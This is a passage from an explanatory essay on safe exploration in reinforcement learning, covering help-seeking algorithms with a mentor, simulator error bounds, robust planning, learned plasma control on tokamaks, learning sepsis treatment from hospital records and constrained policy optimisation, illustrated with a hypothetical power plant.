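Here x is the present state, x′ is an earlier state in which the system asked for help, and m(x) and m(x′) are the mentor's actions in those states. μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two states, and L is a fixed number. In words, if the system is in x and takes the action the mentor took in x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the chance under the mentor's action in x by at most L times the distance between the states.

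If L is 0.0001 per degree and only the temperature differs, then copying at 31 degrees what the operator did at 30 raises the risk by at most 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, this added risk could again reduce the chance of survival to 37 per cent, so the system has to limit either how far it extrapolates or how often it is wrong.

Networks that trip at a threshold are a difficult case here too. Plaut and colleagues (2025) discuss a medical equivalent, in which a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is much more dangerous than a 3 mm one. They argue that the condition then fails only if the state is described naively, because a better description would place the two spots far apart. They add that the system doesn't need the full description, only a way to measure how far the present state is from the nearest one it has asked about. For a grid, that measure would still have to jump at the threshold,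 and anyone who could build it would already know a good deal about where the network trips.

### Asking less often can still be fatal

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with local generalisation, if a system asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its expected regret in the worst case goes to 1 as the run gets longer. Regret here is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the system's, so a regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to survive and the system is certain not to.

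The proof divides the range of possible states into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one gives no information about the other sections. The wrong action is only slightly risky, because local generalisation doesn't allow the risk to rise steeply within a narrow section. There are more sections than questions, so the system has to guess in most of them. But there are also far more steps than sections, so the small risks add up.

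For example, in a run of one million steps with 30,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the system guesses in at least 29,000 sections and makes about 480,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 120,000. Its chance of surviving the run is about 2 per cent.

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell rule this out by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and they give two precise definitions of "limited".

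The first uses the VC dimension, which for a choice between two actions is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible combination of actions. For rules of the form "disconnect a neighbourhood above a certain temperature", it is 1, because some rules disconnect at 30 degrees and others don't, but no rule disconnects at 30 and not at 35. A finite VC dimension suffices if the states are also smooth, meaning that the probability of any region of states is at most a fixed multiple of its probability under a uniform distribution. Without smoothness, an adversary could keep picking temperatures that previous answers leave undecided and force mistakes without end. The second way is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes that even such an adversary can force, but this condition is stricter and temperature thresholds don't meet it.

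An operator who follows a written procedure with a few thresholds would fit these assumptions. An operator who relies on experience and a look at the sky fits them less clearly, as do three operators on different shifts who would each act differently, because the mentor in the model always acts the same way in the same state.

### The algorithm

The 2025 paper gives a concrete version for two actions:

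1. The software starts with a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the known class, each with the same weight.
2. At each step the system observes the state and draws a proposed action from the candidates according to their weights.
3. It looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose that same action.
4. If there is none within a distance ε, the system asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state and the answer.
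5. If there is one, the system takes the proposed action.
6. At each step, familiar or not, there is also a small fixed probability that the system asks the mentor anyway. It then reduces the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.

The random questions limit how many times the system departs from what the mentor would have done. The distance check limits how much risk each departure adds, since an action borrowed from a state within ε adds at most Lε. If ε shrinks at the right rate as runs get longer, the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the system asks both go to zero.

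The system never observes a reward. Plaut and colleagues think this is realistic, because an operator can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

The 2024 model, though, compared the system with a mentor in the same states, so a system that had steered itself into a bad position would have been measured against a mentor in that position. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a system could earn nearly as much reward as its mentor, with ever fewer questions, when its actions have irreversible effects and nobody resets it.

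The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. It compares separate runs by the mentor and the system from the same starting point, so every step the mentor spends in Heaven while the system is in Hell adds to the system's shortfall. The proof splits this shortfall into the part due to reaching worse states than the mentor and the part due to choosing worse actions in them. Local generalisation now also applies to the transition function, which means that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. A system that rarely departs from the mentor, and then only slightly, therefore tends to stay in the kinds of states the mentor would have reached.

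Kosoy had already proved a guarantee for systems that ask for help in irreversible environments, but only when there are finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. In that setting, a system can eventually ask about every state.

### How many questions a plant would need

For both regret and the number of questions, the main term in the 2025 bounds is

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

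where n is the dimension of the state, the number of separate measurements needed to describe it. Dividing by T gives the share of steps on which the system asks, T^(−1/(2n + 2)). The table applies this to a plant that makes 35,040 decisions a year, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Measurements in the state | Share of decisions referred to the mentor in a one-year run | Length of run at which the share is 10% |
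|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 104 days |
| 2 | 17% | 29 years |
| 5 | 42% | 29 million years |
| 10 | 62% | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

The plant's state includes the demand in each of ten neighbourhoods and a price, so it belongs near the bottom of the table. The table's figures are worst-case upper bounds, and an actual system might ask far fewer questions. But the theorem gives an operator no useful assurance that the questions will become rare within the life of the plant.

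Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They cite bounds that are barely sublinear for large n, the computing needed to build the list of candidate policies, and the assumption that the system measures distances between states perfectly. They expect that starting with a set of past records would improve the bounds considerably, because the system would no longer have to ask questions across the whole range of states.

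### Noticing that a state is unfamiliar

The distance check in step 3 is an idealised detector of unfamiliar states. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, including Plaut, tested how well real detectors work in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). They trained a novice program on easier versions of a task and tested it on harder ones, where it could hand control to an expert program but received a penalty for doing so. They compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and simulated robot arms.

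No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. A neural network built to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse in 10 of the 19 than simple scores of the novice's confidence in its own action. A handover policy trained directly on the test conditions did much better than any of the practical methods in 10 environments, so the information needed to ask at the right time was often available, but the practical methods failed to use it.

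Danesh and colleagues measured reward minus a penalty for asking for help, and a system that asks at random can do well by that measure. But random asking would be useless against an irreversible mistake, because only luck would make the system ask before the one step that causes it.

AI agents that write software have a similar weakness. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent could recover this information by asking a simulated human. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading models in the spring of 2026, solved 90.7 per cent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3 per cent when it had to work out what to ask. On the programming tasks, the figure fell from 69.1 to 9.4 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex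 asked about only 14 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. Often the agents were confident in a wrong belief and did not notice that anything was missing.

Newer models have since replaced these, and training can improve the skill. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking well, its questions and its success rate both improved, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

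Another of their results matters more for irreversible actions. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Most gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. A programmer can throw away a bad draft, but if a controller identifies missing information only after opening a breaker, it may be too late to ask.

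### Whether the mentor can help in time

The theorems compare the system with its mentor, so they guarantee nothing useful if the mentor is bad. If the operator survives each decision with probability 0.9999, a controller that matches the operator has the same 37 per cent chance of lasting 104 days. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this. They want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if there isn't one, it may be better not to build the application.

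The theorems also assume that the mentor answers at once. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a robot while doing a second task. Twenty participants, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking objects the robot had detected. In one session, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had stopped moving or exploring for a set time. In the third, it used a policy, learned from simulated missions, that predicted whether help would be useful.

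| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy asked for help less often and at better moments, which got more done with less strain on the supervisor. The difference in recovery time was too small to be statistically reliable, and more than a third of the policy's alerts did not lead to help that worked. A stuck robot can stand still for 11 seconds with little harm, but a controller whose network is about to trip may not have that long to wait.

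The two methods also differ on when to request help. The algorithm from the theorems requests it whenever a state is unfamiliar, on the assumption that the mentor knows what to do. The policy that Jiang and colleagues trained sends most of its alerts when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and the human is likely to be useful. That makes sense for a robot that might waste a few minutes. But the policy tends not to send an alert when a situation is unfamiliar to the machine and the human doesn't understand it either. On a power grid, an irreversible mistake seems most likely in those situations.

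Even a competent and fast mentor may not know which action is best. If the operator of the plant with four neighbourhoods wrongly believes, as its engineers did, that households hardly react to prices, a controller that copies the operator will be as safe as the operator but will keep disconnecting neighbourhoods. Kosoy's method can do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. An operator who never raises the price doesn't meet the second condition.

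### Doing nothing instead of asking

Mentors cost money, and there may not be enough of them as more systems are deployed. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies a system without a mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always gives a reward of zero. The policy works well on familiar inputs, but its losses on unfamiliar ones can be arbitrarily large.

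Liaw and Plaut's results support caution but also show its limits. A system that follows the policy on its first step, whatever the input, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from anything familiar, however, no algorithm can bring the average regret to zero, because there is nowhere safe to begin learning. They give an algorithm that acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and only where the evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the bound again worsens exponentially with the dimension.

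Abstaining produces no information about what the policy would have done, so a system that abstains too readily learns as little as the plant that only disconnects. The method also needs a harmless way of doing nothing. The plant has none on an overloaded evening, because demand still exceeds supply by 100 kW if the controller abstains.

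## The case for simulators and logged data

A mentor can make exploration safer, but the trials still take place on the real plant. A simulator lets the system run them in software instead. The 22.1 million trials that would take 630 years on the plant take about six hours on a simulator that runs 1,000 a second. If a simulated price rise trips the network, an engineer can restart the program. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a system with a faithful simulator can try both actions in it, reset after each, and then choose correctly in the real world.

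Logged data are records of past operation under some other policy. They cost even less than simulation because the trials have already been run. Either method works only to the extent that the simulator or the records match what the real system will do under a new policy.

### A racing agent that stopped learning before the race

Gazi and colleagues give the example of a program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a highly realistic car-racing simulator. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, against varied opponents and not only copies of itself, so that it could cope with unfamiliar driving. They then froze the policy, so the program learned nothing more while it raced.

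Gazi and colleagues attribute the success partly to the faithful simulator, which allowed large-scale exploration without real crashes. It also helped that the physics, the controls, the reward and the information available to the program hardly changed between races, even though the opponents did, so the policy didn't go out of date.

However, the champions were also driving in Gran Turismo, so the simulator was the deployment environment. The case shows what reinforcement learning can do with a near-perfect simulator, but not how good an imperfect one must be to be useful.

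### How a small error grows along a plan

The simulation lemma gives a worst-case bound that grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the plan.

The square comes from adding up errors that grow with each step. If a model can misplace a small share of the probability at each step, the misplaced share after t steps can be t times as large. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives an error bound that grows in proportion to H for a system whose only reward comes after H steps. A power plant earns a reward at every step, so the errors from all H steps add up, and 1 + 2 + … + H is about H²/2.

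Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the classic bound overcounts, because a model cannot misplace more than all of its probability. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward function is known exactly, their bound is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

The table compares the two bounds for a model error ε of 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Classic bound on the error | Tighter bound |
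|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

An error that has little effect over 10 steps can account for five-sixths of the value over 1,000 steps, which is about ten days at one decision every 15 minutes.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches their bound, which proves that the bound cannot be tightened further. In an equivalent case for the plant, a network earns 1 per step while it is running and 0 forever after it collapses. In reality it collapses with probability 0.005 at each step, but in the simulator it never does. With γ = 0.99, the simulator gives a value of 100, while the true value is 66.9. The simulator's collapse probability is off by only 0.005 at each step, yet it overstates the policy's value by about half.

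### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

So far the policy has been fixed. Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated value, regardless of whether that value comes from the plant's physics or from a programming error in the simulator.

Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true value of 50, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. The policy that looks best will have a simulated value of about 62.5 on average, or about 74 with a million candidates. All of this apparent gain is error, and it grows as more candidates are searched. Lobel and Parr's bound doubles for the same reason when the policy comes from optimising in the wrong model, since the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy as well as too high for the chosen one.

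*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in terms of the model's error, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. The bound is therefore small for a policy that stays where the model is accurate. But training steers the policy toward errors that produce reward the real system would not give. If a grid simulator left out the heating of overloaded lines, a controller trained in it would learn to overload them, because the extra capacity would have no drawback in the simulator.

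### Training in many simulated worlds

One remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the software draws new values for uncertain quantities, such as how strongly households respond to prices, how much a line can carry, or how late a sensor reading arrives. It searches for the policy with the highest average value across these simulated worlds. A trick that works only because of one wrong number no longer helps, because it fails in most of the other worlds. If the range of simulated worlds is wide enough, the real world should fall within it.

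*Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists theoretical results that bound how much a policy can lose when it moves from randomised simulation to reality. The survey *World Models* (2026) cites a proof that the move can succeed without any real-world samples if the simulated worlds cover reality well enough. The survey also explains that randomisation is often insufficient because it only varies the parameters of a fixed physics engine, whose structure may be wrong. For example, changing the parameters of a simulator that has no equation for line heating will not make it model that effect.

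A policy with a memory can gain more from randomised training. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes meta-learning, in which a policy learns to adapt as the simulation's parameters vary. In a simulator of the plant, household response would differ between episodes and the controller could not observe it directly. The controller would therefore learn to explore by raising the price on the first hot evening, watching demand, and stopping after a few failures. It would still have to run these trials on the real plant, but it would need far fewer than 738.

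### Planning for the worst case

Robust planning uses a set of possible transition functions, 𝒫, instead of a single estimate. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a policy's robust value as the lowest expected reward it would earn under any function in the set. The planner picks the policy for which that lowest value is highest:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P)

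Planning for the average case and planning for the worst case can lead to different decisions. In the plant with four neighbourhoods, suppose the engineers know only that a price rise works with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. If every value in that range is equally likely, a price rise costs 7 on average, against 10 for a disconnection, so a controller that minimises average cost raises the price. In the worst case, p is 0.1 and a price rise costs 11, so a robust controller disconnects a neighbourhood.

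If p is 0.7, the robust controller again makes the mistake of never trying a price rise. But if a failed price rise could black out the city, most operators would still want the robust controller.

Robust planning is also hard to compute. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that for uncertainty sets of arbitrary shape, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast on all large problems, so planners usually assume that the set is rectangular. In the simplest version, an imaginary adversary picks the worst transition probabilities independently for each state and action, so the planner can work through the states one at a time, much as in ordinary planning.

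This makes the plan more pessimistic than the engineers' uncertainty warrants. The adversary can make households ignore prices at both 30 and 31 degrees, and can set all 300 of the plant's state-action pairs to their worst values at once. Real households that respond at 30 degrees will probably respond at 31. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a book-length introduction, also covers sets without this property. One, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how many transitions can go wrong.

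### Plasma control, from simulator to machine

Fusion research offers a strong example of these methods working on real equipment. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma in place. Its controller has to adjust the coils thousands of times a second because some instabilities grow within milliseconds.

Learning by trial and error on a tokamak would be a bad idea because plasma disruptions can put severe loads on its structure. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) under existing control methods. The plasma was disrupted in 38 per cent of them, and loss of vertical control caused 77 per cent of those disruptions.

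Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies for TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland:

1. The team specified the plasma's desired current, position and shape, and wrote a reward function for reaching them.
2. Learning software practised in a physics simulator, usually with 5,000 copies running in parallel for one to three days.
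3. For each episode, the software drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile, from ranges the team had identified in past experiments. It hid these values from the policy.
4. The simulator reproduced the sensors' noise and delay and the power supplies' offsets.
5. Where the team knew the simulator was inaccurate, it ended the episode with a large penalty, so the policy learned to stay away.
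6. The finished policy ran on the real machine with no further adjustment, setting the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

In a basic test, the team wanted to keep the current within 5 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 centimetres. Typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. In another test, the policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

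The fifth step deals directly with the tendency to exploit errors, but only errors that engineers already know about. For example, TCV's power supplies can stick at zero current when the current changes direction. The team knew about this fault, so it penalised currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply more voltage when the current crossed zero.

Later work improved the method. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65 per cent better shape accuracy in simulation, training at least three times as fast, and new experiments on TCV. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues trained each controller for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, in under 24 hours on a small computing cluster. The controllers reached their targets from the first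 discharge.

The DIII-D experiments also show that controllers can lose accuracy at the edge of the simulated range. When one early controller ran with stronger heating than in its reference case, it kept the plasma centred, but the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Another, trained on a less well-confined type of plasma, made larger errors until the heating stopped. Subbotin and colleagues then changed how the simulator varied temperature and pressure. In most of the later discharges, the best controller's average shape error was below 1.2 centimetres.

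In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) randomised equipment faults instead. In each training episode, the software switched off each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30 per cent, which produced one policy that tolerates many combinations of broken sensors. The policy then carried out two changes of plasma shape on the real DIII-D tokamak.

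The EXL-50U study shows how much real data an accurate simulator can need. Xing and colleagues rebuilt their simulator from recorded discharges, with new equations for every 10 milliseconds. They still had to multiply the simulated position reading by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for another, and add realistic noise. Without those corrections, the simulated plasma in the second discharge tended to go out of control, though the real plasma had not.

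After 100,000 simulated steps, equal to about 10 seconds of plasma at the controller's normal rate, their policy was ready to run on the real machine. It took over for part of more than ten real discharges and held the plasma steady each time. In the seven the team analysed in detail, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the existing controller's, and the policy used less coil voltage.

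These results are much better than the simulation lemma's worst case. One reason is that a plasma controller measures and corrects its error thousands of times a second, which keeps many of the model's mistakes from accumulating. Xing and colleagues strengthened this effect in simulation by adding a term that builds up while the plasma stays off target. On a discharge the policy had not trained on, the term cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error by nearly 80 per cent.

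*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) lists work on learned magnetic control for at least five tokamaks by October 2026, some of it only in simulation. The paper's own controller, so far tested only in simulation, does the harder job of building up a plasma from its small early state. It formed the desired configuration in 86 per cent of 1,024 test cases and kept it to the end in 58 per cent. During training, a policy could earn a fairly good reward by holding the small plasma steady and never trying to build it up. The exploration problem therefore exists in a simulator too, but a failed attempt there uses only computing time.

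Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to use TORAX, a plasma simulator from Google DeepMind, to help optimise its SPARC reactor before switching it on fully, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025). In late August 2026, the company still expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months", according to Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026). Until SPARC runs, engineers cannot correct a simulator against its discharges, the way Xing and colleagues did for EXL-50U.

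Tokamaks suit this approach better than cities do. A discharge is short, the next one starts afresh, and a conventional controller can take over outside the test window. Engineers also have good equations for magnets and plasma, and for a city's power lines, but none as good for how households respond to a price.

### What records can and cannot teach

Where no good simulator exists, there may be years of logs to learn from. Their value depends on their coverage of the states the new policy would reach and the actions it would take. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that logs may contain far less data, with far less variety, than learning algorithms need.

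Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's large archive of past experiments but doubted that it was varied enough. Different coil voltages can produce the same plasma shape, and there may be no records for a new shape. A simulator can produce data for the shape the team wants.

Software that learns from logs needs protection against the same optimism that spoils training in a simulator. An action with few records may look excellent by luck. A common remedy is to penalise actions in proportion to the uncertainty about them, replacing the reward R(s, a) with

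R(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is a measure of uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the learner is.

Suppose the logs of the plant with four neighbourhoods contain 1,000 disconnections and four price rises, of which three worked. The estimated cost of a price rise is 4.5. Let u be 1/√n for an action with n records, and let λ be 15. The penalty raises the cost of a price rise to 12 but the cost of a disconnection only to about 10.5, so the controller keeps disconnecting. If the logs contained 25 price rises with 18 successes, the penalised cost would be 7.8 and the controller would switch to raising the price.

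The penalty prevents rash decisions, but it can't supply the missing 21 price rises. A policy learned this way can improve on the operators only where they have varied their behaviour enough, perhaps because different shifts had different habits.

### Judging a new policy by old records

Before anyone uses a new policy, its developers want to know whether it is better than the old one. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records made under the old policy. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past sequences of decisions that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a sequence is the product, over all its steps, of

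(probability of the recorded action under the new policy) / (its probability under the old policy)

The average of the weighted rewards is then a correct estimate of the new policy's value, provided that the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take and that the old policy's action probabilities are known.

The problem arises because a sequence's weight is a product over its decisions. Suppose the new policy always takes one particular action in each state, and the operators took that action with probability q. A sequence of H decisions that all agree with the new policy has weight 1/qᴴ, and every other sequence has weight zero. The variance of the weights is 1/qᴴ − 1, which grows exponentially with H. The table gives the share of recorded sequences with nonzero weight.

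| Agreement at each decision | Sequences of 18 decisions | Sequences of 96 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 38% |
| 90% | 15% | 1 in 24,700 |
| 50% | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 8 × 10²⁸ |

Plant operators who make a decision every 15 minutes make 96 a day. If they agree with the new policy nine times out of ten, they will agree with it for a full day about once in 68 years. Importance sampling therefore works best for short sequences and for policies close to the old one.

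Developers can instead fit a transition model to the logs and run the new policy in that model. This avoids the product of ratios but brings back the model errors covered by the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr describe as a key step in analysing such estimates.

### Treating sepsis by the records

Intensive care is a natural place to try learning from logs. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of drugs to use to raise blood pressure. Nobody would let software try random doses on patients, but hospitals have detailed records.

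Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, used software to learn a treatment policy from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at an American hospital. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, with one decision every four hours for up to three days. They then tested the policy on records from other hospitals, using importance sampling, and estimated that its value was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

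With one decision every four hours for three days, each patient has at most 18 decisions, so the data contain at most about 307,000 decisions for 18,750 pairs of state and action. That averages at most about 16 decisions per pair, and doctors' choices are spread very unevenly across the pairs.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how thin coverage in logged data can produce a bad policy. A policy learned from sepsis records recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which made little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the algorithm selected an option with almost no evidence over options with known bad results. The paper also warns that importance sampling may rest on very few patients, even when the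 full data set is large.

The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy is weak evidence too. When doctors depart from usual doses, it is often because a patient is doing badly, and some of what they see at the bedside is never recorded. Patients with unusual doses might then die more often even if the doses helped them. The same problem arises with a utility that raises prices on the hottest evenings.

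In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another drug. Their learned rule would have started it in 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent, and patients whose treatment followed the rule died less often. Restricting the choice to one drug makes coverage much easier to achieve. But this study also used existing records, so the difference in deaths may partly reflect sicker patients receiving different treatment. A randomised trial would remove that doubt by letting chance decide which patients' doctors receive the recommendations, but it would require using the rule on real patients.

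### Simulators learned from data

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what follows each action, so it can serve as a simulator that nobody had to program. It is a large-scale transition model that often predicts video. Its errors accumulate with each simulated step, so researchers have often kept runs in learned models short. Luo and colleagues cite work that limits them to fewer than ten steps.

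By 2025, agents could handle much longer tasks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. During training, the agent practised only inside a world model learned from recordings, never in the actual game.

Physical robots have also benefited from logged data. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, which shows how objects move but not which commands moved them. They then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The resulting model enabled robot arms in two laboratories to pick up and place objects, although the team had collected no data from the robots in either lab.

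Because the model learns mostly from video, both results greatly reduce the need for records that pair actions with their effects, but neither eliminates it. The 62 hours of robot data contained the kind of arm movements the robots later had to make. A million hours of footage of a city on hot evenings would show when people switch on their air conditioning, but not what they would do if the price of electricity went up.

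*Predict the Reward, Not the World* proposes replacing the simulation with a model that directly estimates the final reward of each candidate action, so error doesn't build up over a long simulated run. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε, however many steps separate the action from the reward. To train such a model for the plant, engineers would still need examples of price rises and what followed.

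## The case for safe reinforcement learning

The logs of the plant with four neighbourhoods lacked 21 price rises that a cautious learner needed. Supporters of safe reinforcement learning would let the controller try those price rises on the real plant, as long as it stays within stated limits on danger while it learns. The software needs some prior knowledge to work out which trials are safe enough, but no mentor has to demonstrate each unfamiliar action. The methods differ in how much knowledge they require and in the guarantees they provide.

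### A budget for harm

Most of these methods describe the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process with at least one extra function, c(s, a), which measures the harm done in a step, such as the electricity that customers need and do not get. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the budget. Both totals usually discount later steps by γ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) allows any number of cost functions, each with its own budget.

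Engineers could instead subtract harm from the reward. They would then have to decide how much money an outage is worth, and the controller could black out a street whenever doing so earned enough elsewhere. A separate budget for harm limits how much the controller can cause, regardless of what it would earn. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration.

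However, the budget limits only the average energy withheld per year. Disconnecting one 275 kW neighbourhood for three hours withholds 825 kWh, while a 12-hour blackout in a city that draws 500 MW withholds 6 million kWh. With a budget of 6,000 kWh a year, the controller may either disconnect a neighbourhood seven times a year or run a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of blacking out the city. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to measuring safety by expected cost because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring how many harmful steps occur in a row.

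A constraint on the average yearly loss also limits the chance of a very large loss in a single year. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the loss reaches k times the budget is at most 1/k. With a budget of 6,000 kWh, the chance of losing 6 million kWh in a year is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, but the constraint does not require it to be any lower.

The engineers can instead set the cost to 1 the first time the network trips and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of a trip, and they can set the budget at 1 in 100,000. But the controller then needs an estimate of a very small probability before it acts. Getting that estimate by counting trips would take about 300,000 trials without a trip, so it has to come from another source.

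### Keeping the limits during learning

A well-chosen limit is of little use on a live plant if the controller stays within it only after years of practice. A common approach, the Lagrangian method, multiplies the quantity being limited by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The software raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit, so the policy tends to settle near the limit. But the weight rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method can be relied on to keep the policy within its limits only once learning has converged.

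Achiam and colleagues tried to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. Their algorithm changes the policy a little at a time, and uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of the next one. A number δ limits how far the two can differ. They prove that the next policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the most by which the new choice of action could change expected cost in any one state. Suppose γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and no step costs more than 1. The formula then allows an excess of 140, although the worst possible policy costs only 100. To bring the excess down to 1, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller, and learning would be extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the strictly guaranteed update takes steps too small for practice, and they promise only "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration.

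Their algorithm enforced its constraints in simulated robot locomotion. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), Lagrangian methods stayed within their safety limits more consistently than that algorithm on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues published. Neither approach guarantees that any single run is safe.

The strictest methods guarantee that the limits hold with high probability throughout learning. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets each update use at most half of the safety margin that the data establish with confidence. The probability that every policy the system runs over T updates stays within its limits is then at least 1 − Tδ, where δ is the risk allowed per update. For 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates, δ has to be 0.00005.

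A promise of safety can mean that each policy's average cost stays within a set limit, or that the system never enters an unsafe state. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) aim for the second in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, because a single violation may be enough to cause damage.

### Growing a safe area from a known start

The idea behind their method goes back to SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm that engineers use to tune running machines. They start with settings they know to be safe. The software fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and tries a new setting only if the lower end of that setting's predicted performance range is above a safety threshold. Each result narrows the predictions for nearby settings, so the set of permitted settings grows.

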